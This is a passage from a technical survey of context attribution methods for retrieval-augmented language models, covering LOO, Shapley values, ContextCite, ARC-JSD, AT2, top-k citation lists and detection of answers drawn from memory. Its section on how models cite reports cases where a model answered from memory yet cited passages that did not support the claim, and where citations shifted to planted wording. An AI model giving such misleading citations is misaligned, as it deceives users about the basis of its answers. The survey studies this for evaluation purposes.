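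Nematov and colleagues also tested 20 sets of documents in which the model had to combine two facts. In one set, one document named the most popular actor on an imaginary planet, and the other gave that actor's salary. Every method gave the salary document a higher score, whichever came first, and the average over all 20 sets showed the same pattern. They conclude that the methods undervalue the document that names the actor. But if the other document gave the only salary in the context, the model may have been able to guess the answer from that document alone. In that case, the documents weren't perfect complements, and the lower score was justified.

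A more controlled comparison found almost no difference between LOO and sampled Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network with 3 million parameters to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question, then used that network to score each sentence with both methods. Accuracy below is the share of cases in which a supporting sentence ranked above an irrelevant one.

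| Dataset | Accuracy, Shapley | Accuracy, LOO | Time, Shapley | Time, LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.784 | 0.779 | 1.9 s | 0.8 s |
| MS MARCO | 0.773 | 0.773 | 89.6 s | 47.2 s |

Another test measured how often each method kept all five relevant sentences hidden in a longer text. LOO did so in 68.5% of cases on average. The Shapley method did so in 65.5% of cases with 50 random orders and needed 500 to reach 68.7%. Sampling adds noise, which can outweigh the advantage of the Shapley value when there are few duplicates.

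LOO did surprisingly well here, given that Chen and colleagues trained the network specifically to give supporting sentences high Shapley values. These results don't contradict those of Nematov and colleagues, who measured the effect of removing several documents from a language model's input. Chen and colleagues instead compared the rankings with labels of relevant sentences, and they took their scores from the small network rather than from a language model's log-probabilities.

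Chen and colleagues also constructed an example with duplicates. The question was about the latest standard dose of a painkiller and who had issued it, and two sentences supported each part of the answer. LOO gave these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, about what it gave a sentence on hallway lighting. Their Shapley scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. The example shows the expected failure, but not how often it happens.

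Patel and colleagues wanted to divide payments among the publishers whose pages a search engine uses. LOO is a poor basis for this because two newspapers that report the same fact would each earn almost nothing. Their method, MaxShapley, has a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. For each point, a set of sources gets the rating of its best source, which makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate.

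Suppose one source supports a key point with a rating of 0.4 and another with a rating of 1.0. They split the first 0.4 equally and the better source receives the remaining 0.6, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Two sources rated 1.0 would receive 0.5 each. If a publisher owned two of three equally good copies, it would receive two thirds of the credit, so a payment system would also have to group copies by owner.

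On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values. The sources it selected had an overlap of 0.88 with human annotations, where 1 means identical sets. Kernel SHAP used about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach similar quality.

MaxShapley avoids this computation because it never reruns the answering model with a source removed. It therefore measures how well a source supports the answer, not how much it influences the model. Its formula also can't represent perfect complements, because a set is never worth more than the sum of its members' separate values. The passage that names Lindqvist as the designer would get credit only if the rating model rated it as supporting a key point by itself.

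## Which other methods find influential passages, and at what cost?

Shapley values handle repeated passages better than LOO scores, but they take more runs of the model. Several other methods are designed to use fewer runs or to get more information from the same number. These methods also measure different things, so two of them can rank the same passages differently without either being wrong.

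### ContextCite: random removals and a simple formula

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to score the sources without a separate run for each one. It has four steps:

1. Keep each source with a probability of one half and remove the rest.
2. Run the model over the remaining text and record the probability p of the original response.
3. Repeat this with new random selections, between 32 and 256 times in their tests.
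4. Find the weights that best predict p from the sources in each selection. These weights are the scores.

The prediction formula is

**log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the sources in the input**

The left-hand side is the logit of p. It suits a sum of weights better than a probability does because it can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1. The logit is almost the same as the log-probability for an unlikely response, but more sensitive to changes in p for a likely one. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the log-probability falls by 0.6 and the logit by 4.4.

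ContextCite finds the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. A source gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty it adds.

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are sources. LASSO can work with far fewer if only a few sources matter. Suppose only one of 98 sentences affects the response. The response is then likely in every run that includes this sentence and unlikely in every other run. An irrelevant sentence has a one-in-two chance of fitting that pattern in any given run, so its chance of fitting it in all of ten runs is 1 in 1,024. Ten runs are therefore probably enough to rule out all 97 irrelevant sentences, and twice as many sentences would take only one more run. In general, finding k influential sources among d takes on the order of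 k × log d runs.

In the example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the changes in probability. The method predicted less accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

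With 32 runs, ContextCite saves more work over LOO as the context gets longer. Each run includes about half of the sentences, so 32 runs take 640 units of work for the earlier case with 40 sentences. Exact LOO takes 1,560 units, or 780 with key-value caching. Caching does little for ContextCite because most random selections drop one of the first two sentences. For 98 sentences, ContextCite takes about 1,570 units and LOO with caching takes about 4,750. With 256 runs, ContextCite would take more work than cached LOO in both cases.

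### What a ContextCite weight means

A ContextCite weight is roughly a source's average effect when a random half of the other sources is missing, whereas an LOO score is its effect when all the others are present. If the sources' effects are independent, as those of the two sentences about Antarctica nearly were, the two methods agree except for their units.

The methods score duplicates differently. The two passages that both dated the opening of the Alder Bridge to 1932 had LOO scores of only 0.05, but each has an average effect of 1.95 in log-probability over random selections, the same as its Shapley value. With many copies, the average effect and the Shapley value differ. If ten passages give the date, a particular copy matters only in selections without the other nine, which is one selection in 512. Its average effect is then about 0.01, while its Shapley value is 0.39. Cohen-Wang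 and colleagues warn that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. They recommend setting aside a few random removals and checking whether the weights predict the results.

Random removals can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. LOO removes the middle sentence in only one of its runs, while ContextCite removes it in about half.

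In the main experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the one, three or five sources that each method ranked highest and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. They also summed each method's scores over random subsets of the sources and checked how well the sums ranked the subsets by the response's actual probability. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed LOO, attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

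The second measure favours ContextCite, which learned its weights from the same kind of random selection.

### Choosing the next removal from the results so far

ContextCite draws its selections without using earlier results, so it can waste runs on sources whose effect is already clear. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of selections as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler with a limited number of plays has to divide them between machines that have paid well and machines that might be better. Here each piece of text is a machine, and the program can play several at once.

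*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* uses an algorithm called Linear Thompson Sampling, which estimates a weight for every piece of text and tracks how uncertain the weights are. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights at random and runs the model on the pieces whose drawn weights are positive. It then updates its estimates, using the log-probabilities of the original response as a reward. After a fixed number of runs, the estimated weights are the scores.

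In the bridge example, the first draw might select the biography, the traffic report and the brochure. The model is unlikely to write "1932" without the town history, so the reward is low and the estimates for these three passages fall. A later draw with both the biography and the town history earns a high reward, so the program selects those two more often. Uncertain weights vary more from draw to draw, so the program can test them.

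Pan and colleagues report up to 30% fewer runs than earlier methods on several question-answering datasets, with equal or better attribution quality. At best, this would reduce 32 runs to about 22. The user might still wait longer, because each run has to finish before the program can choose the next selection. ContextCite's runs don't depend on one another, so with enough processors they can all happen at once.

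Favouring useful passages also makes some scores less precise. Once the program estimates that the brochure lowers the reward, it rarely selects the brochure again, so its estimate of the harm improves little. Similarly, if two duplicates both seem useful, most selections will contain both and few will contain only one.

Pan and colleagues say the method suits models available only through an API. But the API would have to return log-probabilities for a response that the user supplies, which rules out the GPT-5 and Claude models.

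### ARC-JSD: comparing all the possible next words

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARC-JSD, which removes one sentence at a time, as exact LOO does, and therefore needs as many runs. After each removal, LOO uses only the probability of the original token at each position in the response, while ARC-JSD compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen2-7B).

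To do this, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P be the list of probabilities with the full context, Q the list without the sentence, and M the average of the two. Then

**JSD = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q / M)**

where each sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common. A sentence's score is the total JSD over all positions in the response, with the original response so far in the input.

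The invented figures below show what this adds for the year in "Lindqvist, 1932". As before, the town history gives 1932 and the brochure gives 1934.

| Passage removed | Probability of "1932" | Probability of "1934" | All other tokens | LOO score | JSD in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | | |
| Town history | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| Brochure | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.7 | 0.28 |

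Because JSD has no sign, the brochure no longer falls to the bottom of the list. But it now ranks above the town history, so a user looking for the source of "1932" would start with the passage that contradicts it. Both measures come from the same runs, so a program could report the JSD for the size of the effect and the LOO score for its direction.

JSD also detects changes among tokens that the model didn't write. If removing a passage moved probability from "1934" to "1935", the LOO score for "1932" would be zero, but the JSD would be positive. Such changes are useful for studying the model's uncertainty but have little to do with why it wrote "1932".

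JSD is at most 1 bit per token, which keeps a single word from dominating the score of a long response. A drop in a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 adds 4.5 to the LOO score, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.0001 adds 9.1. The JSD is about 0.72 bits in the first case and 0.76 in the second, assuming that one other token gains all the lost probability.

### How strong is the evidence for ARC-JSD?

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using questions from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They measured how often the top-ranked sentence was one the dataset's makers had marked as evidence. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the other methods and up to three times as fast.

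The speed comparison is doubtful because Li and colleagues estimate the work for ContextCite from the square of its number of runs, regardless of context length. On MuSiQue, where contexts average 93.6 sentences, this method gives ContextCite with 256 runs 7.5 times as much work as ARC-JSD. If each ContextCite run covers half of the sentences, the true ratio is about 1.4, and with 32 runs ContextCite takes about a sixth of the work of ARC-JSD, although Li and colleagues found it less accurate.

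The datasets also differ from those in the original ContextCite tests, even where the names are the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used entire Wikipedia articles from TyDi QA, averaging 165.8 sentences each. The contexts that Li and colleagues took from TyDi QA average 4.8 sentences. A five-sentence context allows only 32 different selections of sentences, so most of ContextCite's 256 runs would be repeats.

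It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the JSD. Li and colleagues found that it worked better than four other distances between lists of probabilities, but they don't list the plain log-probability drop among them. Since LOO needs the same runs, comparing the JSD with that drop would show directly whether the extra information helps.

When every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues prefer to report that the model used no evidence from the passages. This rule would fail on duplicates. In the earlier example, removing one of two copies lowers the probability of "1932" from about 0.90 to 0.86, a JSD of roughly 0.003 bits. Following the rule, we would report that the model used neither copy, even though the answer depends on them.

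The threshold is also hard to relate to the scores in the paper's examples. One sentence has a score of 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", but with a maximum of 1 bit per token, an answer would need at least 42 tokens to reach that score. The printed scores must be on a different scale from the formula's.

### Attention weights and what they leave out

A model computes attention weights whenever it writes a response, so using them as scores takes almost no extra computation. The usual method adds up the attention from the response to each source and averages it over all attention heads. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, this performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

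One reason is that an average counts all heads equally, even though different heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* illustrates this with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the response, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Attention weights also measure only how much information a head takes from a word, not whether later layers use that information or whether it changes the answer.

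The method introduced in the same paper, AT2, learns how much each head should count:

**score of a source = sum over all heads of (the head's coefficient × its attention from the response to the source)**

AT2 learns the coefficients from random removals, as ContextCite does. For each of 2,000 training examples, it runs the model with 32 random selections of sources. It then adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the sources in a selection predicts the logit of the response as closely as possible. AT2 reuses the same coefficients for every later response, whereas ContextCite learns new weights each time.

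Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a response takes less than half as long as a single forward pass, even if the program has to recompute attention weights that weren't stored. Including training, AT2 takes less computation than ContextCite at 32 runs per response once it has scored about 2,000 responses. AT2 therefore suits a company that runs one open model for a long time, but not someone who wants to check a single answer.

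The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with many removals per response, and better than averaged attention or gradients. It worked almost as well after training on a general set of instructions as after training on the task itself. However, its coefficients are specific to each model, so AT2 must be trained again for a new one. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

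The researchers also applied AT2 to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, treating the sentences of its reasoning as sources. AT2 again performed about as well as removing sources separately for each response. Its scores identify which reasoning steps influenced the final answer. If one of those steps copied a date from a retrieved passage, the user would have to run attribution on that step too to trace the date to the passage.

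AT2 has limits that more training wouldn't remove. Its formula doesn't include interactions between sources. Attention also helps determine the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one in the response. In the paper's example, a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The model probably attends to text about both animals, so the text about dogs can still receive a high score if the model writes "cat".

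### Each paper uses a different test

The published results don't provide a fair ranking of these methods because the studies define a correct score differently. In the AttriBoT tests, the correct sources were those with unusually high LOO scores. The ContextCite and AT2 tests compared scores with the effects of removing groups of sources, and Li and colleagues compared them with sentences that people had marked as evidence. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 11% to 23% in a fourth measure, the accuracy of attribution for individual tokens.

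ContextCite's ranking depends on the test. Li and colleagues found it less accurate than their own method, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats the same procedure, with enough removals, as close to the best AT2 could achieve.

Human labels are a poor test of influence when the model can answer from its training. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025) avoids this problem by planting a fact that the model can't have learned in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" into a long irrelevant text and asked Llama-2-7B for the password. They then tested seven ways of scoring individual tokens, including AT2 and AtMan, which weakens attention to one token at a time.

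They measured the share of the total score that went to the system instructions, the planted sentence and the question. Irrelevant text received more than half of the total even in short prompts, and more than 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods came close to a baseline that gives every token the same score.

These figures may matter less to someone who reads only the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 relevant tokens that score 1 each and 9,900 irrelevant tokens that score 0.1 each. The irrelevant tokens get 91% of the total score, yet the 100 highest scores all belong to relevant tokens. The figures matter more to anyone who adds up token scores to compare passages, because many small scores can give a long irrelevant passage a high total. In an AT2 example, common words and punctuation in the irrelevant text also get substantial scores, so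 small background scores aren't the only problem.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that searches for attention changes that make a chosen output token more likely and uses the size of each change as a score. They report that it is 10% to 30% more accurate than the other methods on tasks with planted messages. But those tasks mostly involve copying one fact from one place, so they barely test how the method handles passages that overlap or have to be combined.

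The table compares what each method measures, how much computation it needs and what access it requires to the model that generated the response.

| Method | What the score measures | Runs per response | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | Drop in log-probability when one source is missing | One per source, plus one | Probabilities of a given response |
| AttriBoT with a proxy | The same drop in a smaller model | Up to one proxy run per source, plus one | Text of the response only |
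| ContextCite | Average effect on the logit when about half of the sources are missing | 32 to 256, all at once if desired | Probabilities of a given response |
| Bandit method | Weight learned from selections that favour useful sources | Up to 30% fewer than other methods, one after another | Probabilities of a given response |
| ARC-JSD | Change in all next-token probabilities when one sentence is missing | One per sentence, plus one | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary |
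| Averaged attention | Attention from the response to the source | None if the weights are stored | Attention weights |
| AT2 | Predicted effect of removals, learned from attention | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights, and probabilities for training |

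## What does a list of the top k passages fail to explain?

Whichever method computes the scores, applications usually show users only the k passages with the highest scores. This top-k list can look the same whether those passages determined the answer or hardly affected it.

### Two identical lists

Suppose someone asks when the Alder Bridge opened, and the model answers "1932" with 90% probability. The table gives two invented sets of scores for the same passages.

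| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| LOO score of the town history | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| LOO score of the biography | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| LOO score of the traffic report | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "1932" without the town history | 2% | 85% |

Both cases produce the same top-three list, with the town history first. In case A, the answer depends almost entirely on the town history. In case B, no single passage matters, either because several passages give the date or because the model could produce it from its training alone.

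One more forward pass with every passage removed would narrow this down. The passages mattered together if the probability of "1932" falls to 2%, but the model could have answered without them if it stays at 80%. Printing the scores beside the passages would at least warn the reader. Ratios are probably clearer than logarithms. The town history makes the answer 49 times as likely in case A and 1.06 times as likely in case B.

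### Choosing k

The simplest option is for an application to always show the same number of sources. A fixed k fills the list even when no passage on it matters, as in case B, and it can also cut the list too early. If an answer names six bridges and each name comes from a different passage, a list of three omits half of the evidence.

A threshold lets the length of the list vary. Under the factor-of-two rule, case A has one relevant passage and case B has none. An empty list is accurate in case B, but it doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. Thresholds work less well for long responses, because small effects add up. A passage that adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each of 100 tokens scores 1.0 and passes the threshold, although it barely affects any of them.

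Liu and colleagues use an outlier test to decide how many sources count as important in each example. The number adapts to the context, but the test compares the scores only with one another, so it could select a passage that made no practical difference. For example, dividing every score by 65 would turn 3.9 into 0.06 without changing which sources are outliers.

A program can also check a list directly by removing all k passages at once and comparing the drop in log-probability with the drop from removing the whole context. In case A, removing the town history alone produces nearly the whole drop. If removing all three listed passages in case B lowers the log-probability by 0.15, but removing the whole context lowers it by 3.9, the list has missed the passages that matter. The program could lengthen the list until the two drops are close, using one forward pass per attempt. The comparison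 is less reliable if some passages contradict the answer, since removing the whole context removes them too.

### Contradictions and long answers

In the original bridge example, a top-three list would include the irrelevant traffic report and omit the brochure that dates the opening to 1934, because the brochure's score is negative. Someone could read all three passages without learning that the date is in dispute. Ranking by the size of the effect, regardless of sign, would put the brochure third, but the list would then need to label it as evidence against the answer.

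Long answers have a different problem, because the score for a whole response is the sum of the scores for its parts. Suppose an answer about the bridge has five sentences. A general history raises the log-probability of each by 0.8, for a total of 4.0. An engineering report raises only that of the sentence about the weight limit, by 3.0. The history ranks first, even though a lorry driver would need the report. Effects can also cancel out, so a passage that raises one sentence's log-probability by 2 and lowers another's by 2 scores zero in total and drops off the list.

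Giving each statement its own list solves most of this. With exact leave-one-out, the separate lists take no additional forward passes, because each pass already gives the probability of every token in the response. The program only has to add them up by sentence.

Hierarchical attribution and proxy pruning need more care because they discard sources according to their first-round scores. If those scores are computed for the whole response, the program may discard the engineering report before it scores the sentence about the weight limit. Keeping the highest-scoring sources for each sentence would prevent this, but it would leave more context to process and reduce the speed-up.

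### Answers from memory

A model can also ignore the passages and answer from parametric memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected context attribution to reveal this by attributing the answer to no part of the context. Scores could in principle show this by all being close to zero, but a top-k list can't because it always contains k passages.

To find out whether the scores do this in practice, researchers need answers whose origin they know. Abbas and colleagues used a fact-substitution test, altering numbers, such as years, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They attributed a claim to the context if it followed the false value and to memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither value, most answers that gave both, and cases where the question contained the value.

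Two answers from Qwen2.5-7B show the difference between using passages and citing them. When given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, an answer that is wrong but came from its sources. When given passages that dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it instead wrote that the empire began in 1037, the date it had already learned, and misleadingly cited two of those passages.

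The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, and five retrieved passages per question.

| Model | Claims with a clear origin | Claims from memory | Share from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
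| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

The share tends to rise with size among the Qwen models, perhaps because larger models remember more facts. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama's share is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Nobody has run the test on much larger models.

### What the memory rates depend on

The rates rise as the false value moves further from the true one. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share from memory was 8.5% when the false year was two to five years from the true one, 13.3% at 18 to 40 years (the default) and 17.6% at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence". The rate for the smallest change is therefore the best guide to ordinary use.

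The prompt also affects how often a model answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 5.4% of cases when the prompt contained no worked examples and in 12.6% when it contained four. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

An early version of the test edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the true year after the year in its text was changed to 2029, so a model could read the right answer in the title and appear to have remembered it. Editing the titles and excluding values that appeared in the question reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

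Some answers fit neither the context label nor the memory label well. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also included the value from its memory and an objection to the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it followed the passages and wrote 2029, then added that the date might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the share from memory from 13.3% to 20%. Three people also judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the labels. The majority agreed with the automatic label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the majority chose memory where the label was context, so by their judgement the test undercounts answers from memory.

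A more basic objection applies to every test that gives a model conflicting information. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such tests confuse the origin of an answer with the way the model resolves the conflict. It instead builds pairs of examples in which the model can draw only on the context or only on its memory. In ordinary retrieval, passages usually agree with what the model knows. A model that writes "1967" when the passages give that wrong year may still rely on memory when they give the correct one, 2007. The measured rates are therefore not estimates of how often models answer from memory in normal use, and the true rate could be much higher.

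Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about real documents and about versions of them with fictitious names and facts. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, but their wrong answers rarely repeated facts from the original document. The substitution test would miss this influence because it counts only answers that repeat the original value, and a list of passages wouldn't show it either.

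### Can the scores identify answers from memory?

Abbas and colleagues used their labelled claims to compare ten methods by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more likely to come from memory than a randomly chosen claim from the context. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect method. For leave-one-out, a low attribution score is the sign that a claim came from memory.

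| Method | Range across the six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with and without context, compared at the disputed word | 0.697–0.877 | 0.79 |
| Whole context removed, entire sentence scored | 0.619–0.751 | 0.70 |
| LOO, highest score of any passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.452–0.553 | 0.51 |
| ContextCite with 64 random removals | 0.507, one model only | |

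LOO does only slightly better than chance, so even if an application printed the scores in case B, a reader could conclude little from their small size. ContextCite did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B, though that result is based on 35 claims from memory and has a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.61. The AttriBoT shortcuts weren't part of the comparison, but they estimate LOO scores, so there is no reason to expect them to do better.

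According to Abbas and colleagues, removing a passage doesn't test whether the answer came from it. Such a test has to make the model choose between the passage and its memory, whereas deleting the passage weakens the evidence for every possible value. If other passages repeat the value, or the model remembers it, deleting the passage has little effect wherever the answer came from. Repetition probably explains part of LOO's poor result, because removing the whole context deletes every copy and did better than LOO on all six models.

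Scoring an entire sentence also dilutes the signal, because a typical sentence has about a dozen tokens and only one of them may carry the disputed value. The best methods measure how much the context changes the model's predictions at that position alone. One uses the change in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ARC-JSD also uses, and does equally well.

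This comparison takes two forward passes regardless of the number of passages. It gives a single score for the whole context, so it could accompany a list but not replace it. A program would also need a way to identify the word in doubt. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and took the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### What a model knows and what it uses

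Even the best methods mainly detect whether the model could produce the value without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the claims, and within these the AUROC was only 0.65. The model answered from memory for only 29 of the 220 and followed the altered passages for the other 191. For the 205 claims whose value it couldn't produce without passages, it answered from memory six times. Prior knowledge therefore makes an answer from memory more likely, but the model still uses the passages most of the time.

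The same limit applies to the extra forward pass suggested for case B. If "1932" remains likely with every passage removed, the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have read the date in the town history.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that no detector they tested is accurate enough to act on. They imagined a system that flags suspicious claims, and measured its precision, the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. The highest value for any model was 0.45, so of 100 flagged claims, 55 would have had sound citations. If c is the cost of missing a claim from memory relative to the cost of a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when

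**precision > 1 / (1 + c)**

If a missed claim and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging helps only when precision exceeds 0.5, and no model reached that. If a missed claim is three times as bad, precision only has to exceed 0.25. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7% for the other models. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms for its most important claims, but it would first have to measure precision for its own model and documents.

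Signals inside the model might do better. Yu and colleagues compared the internal values of nine models with and without a passage in the input, and used the differences to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. They report an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on how likely the model finds the passage's text. They stress that this doesn't identify the source of any particular answer, because a model can take its answer from a passage in the input even if it saw that passage in training.

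Their labels are also doubtful. The supposedly unseen passages came from Wikipedia pages dated after February 2018, but the models date from 2024 and had probably trained on many of those pages. The method may partly detect how long a topic has been in the training data. On another dataset, it did no better than chance.

### How a model attaches its citations

Abbas and colleagues found that models can attach citations to claims they make from memory about as often as to other claims, so a model's own citations may not show what a top-k list leaves out. Two other studies suggest why.

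Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's probability of beginning a citation after its answer.

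For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the important step was matching "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. An early layer processes the name in the document, and the result affects how the model processes the name in the question. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation, although the text of the question was the same in both runs. The values at the answer itself weren't among the most decisive. The model could therefore cite a document about Uganda because it mentions the right country, even if the model already knew the capital.

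Van Dort and Heuss also changed the citations with almost no effect on the correctness of the answers. When they strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared. They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, but they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this result suggests. Their detailed analysis also covers only one model, with one document at a time.

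In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the planted-phrase test of Wallat, Heuss and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon passage, even though the article was still in the context.

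After words were planted in the input, the model's citation changed for 13% of cited sentences across three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% in a dataset of web pages. The planted words must have caused the change, because the input was otherwise identical to the original, for which the model cites the original passage.

Khan and Bhuyan call roughly one in seven Wikipedia-based citations unfaithful, but their test can't establish that. In the Ledger example, the original citation pointed to an article that supports the answer, and nothing shows that the model hadn't used it. The test does show that a citation can follow an answer's wording rather than where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading, since the instructions told the model to answer from the passages and, after the change, the cartoon passage did contain the words it was cited for.

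They then tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as before, though one agent's moved slightly more often on the web pages. None of the rewards depended on whether the citations were right, so there was little reason to expect the citations to improve.

The planted words could also distort leave-one-out scores. They give the model a second place to find Ledger's name, so removing the article would probably lower the answer's probability less than before. A low score for the article and a citation to the cartoon could then seem to confirm each other.

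### Why a short list still helps

Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and found that, for many questions, a few sources account for most of the measurable influence. Such tests underestimate the influence of passages that repeat one another, but they support using a short list when an answer depends on one or two distinctive sentences.

Models also appear to use their passages most of the time. In the substitution tests on ASQA, between 84% and 99% of the claims with a clear origin matched the altered text, even when it contradicted what the model had learned in training. For questions like these, the context usually contains passages that influenced the answer, which a top-k list could include.

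The list can then save a lot of reading. The Natural Questions articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 103 sentences on average and up to 353, so a list of five sentences would direct the reader to about 5% of an average article.

One experiment tested whether a short list makes answers easier to check. Llama-3-8B judged whether its own answer followed from the context, once with the full context and once with only the top-ranked sources, which ContextCite had scored using 256 runs. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better with the short version. Human readers may benefit less, since the checker was a language model. For HotpotQA, the short version included the whole document around each top-ranked sentence. People would probably need the surrounding text too, since a sentence such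 as "It opened in 1932" means little by itself.

Someone who only wants to know when the Alder Bridge opened can start with the first passage on the list. If the town history gives the opening date as 1932, it supports the answer, whether or not the model relied on it. If none of the listed passages mentions the date, the reader should search the rest of the context and then look for another source.

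## Does attribution help to find what went wrong in a retrieval-augmented system?

An engineer who maintains a RAG system has to find out why an answer was wrong. For *RAGTrace*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve researchers and specialists who work with language models. They struggled to tell whether a wrong answer arose because the retriever had missed the relevant text or because the model had misread it. Influence scores can help diagnose some of these faults, but they cover only the text that reached the model.

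### Four faults

Suppose a town's information service says that the Alder Bridge opened in 1934. The bridge really opened in 1932, and the town history gives that date. At least four faults could lead to this answer:

1. The retriever didn't return the town history.
2. The retriever returned it, but the model ignored it.
3. A brochure that gives 1934 outweighed it.
4. The model misread it, perhaps by taking the date of a repair for the opening date.

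Each fault tends to produce a different pattern of LOO scores for the answer "1934":

| Fault | Score of the town history | Score of the brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved | None | Often high, if the brochure is in the input |
| Ignored | Near zero | High, or near zero if the date came from memory |
| Outweighed | Negative, because removing it makes "1934" more likely | High |
| Misread | High | Near zero, or no score if it isn't in the input |

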